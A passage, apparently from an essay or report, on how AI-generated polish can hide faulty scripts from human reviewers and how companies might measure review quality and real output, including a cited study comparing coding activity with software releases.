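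If some of the extra scripts in this example come from people who don't know the equipment, the share with a serious fault might rise from 10% to 20%. With 15 minutes per script, the reviewer would accept eight faulty scripts a week, ten times as many as before. The scripts could all look equally professional, because the model would supply the comments, consistent names and tidy layout that reviewers once took as signs of a careful author.

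The company could measure the problem directly by having someone recheck a random sample of accepted scripts for 30 minutes each, without knowing who wrote them. At the same 80% detection rate, rechecking 100 scripts would reveal, on average, about two faults before the change and about four after it. That difference is too small to separate from chance, and the check would take 50 hours. Planting scripts with known faults among the ordinary submissions would take less time and measure the share of faults the reviewer misses.

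Counting finished products is another way to avoid mistaking activity for progress. Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. At those rates, each release involves a little over twice as much coding activity as before. Review could be slowing releases, but some of the extra activity may be experiments that nobody meant to release, or the same work split into smaller steps. Many companies also release software on a fixed schedule, regardless of how much code is ready. A 30% increase would still be substantial if the releases are as good as before, but counting them doesn't measure their quality.
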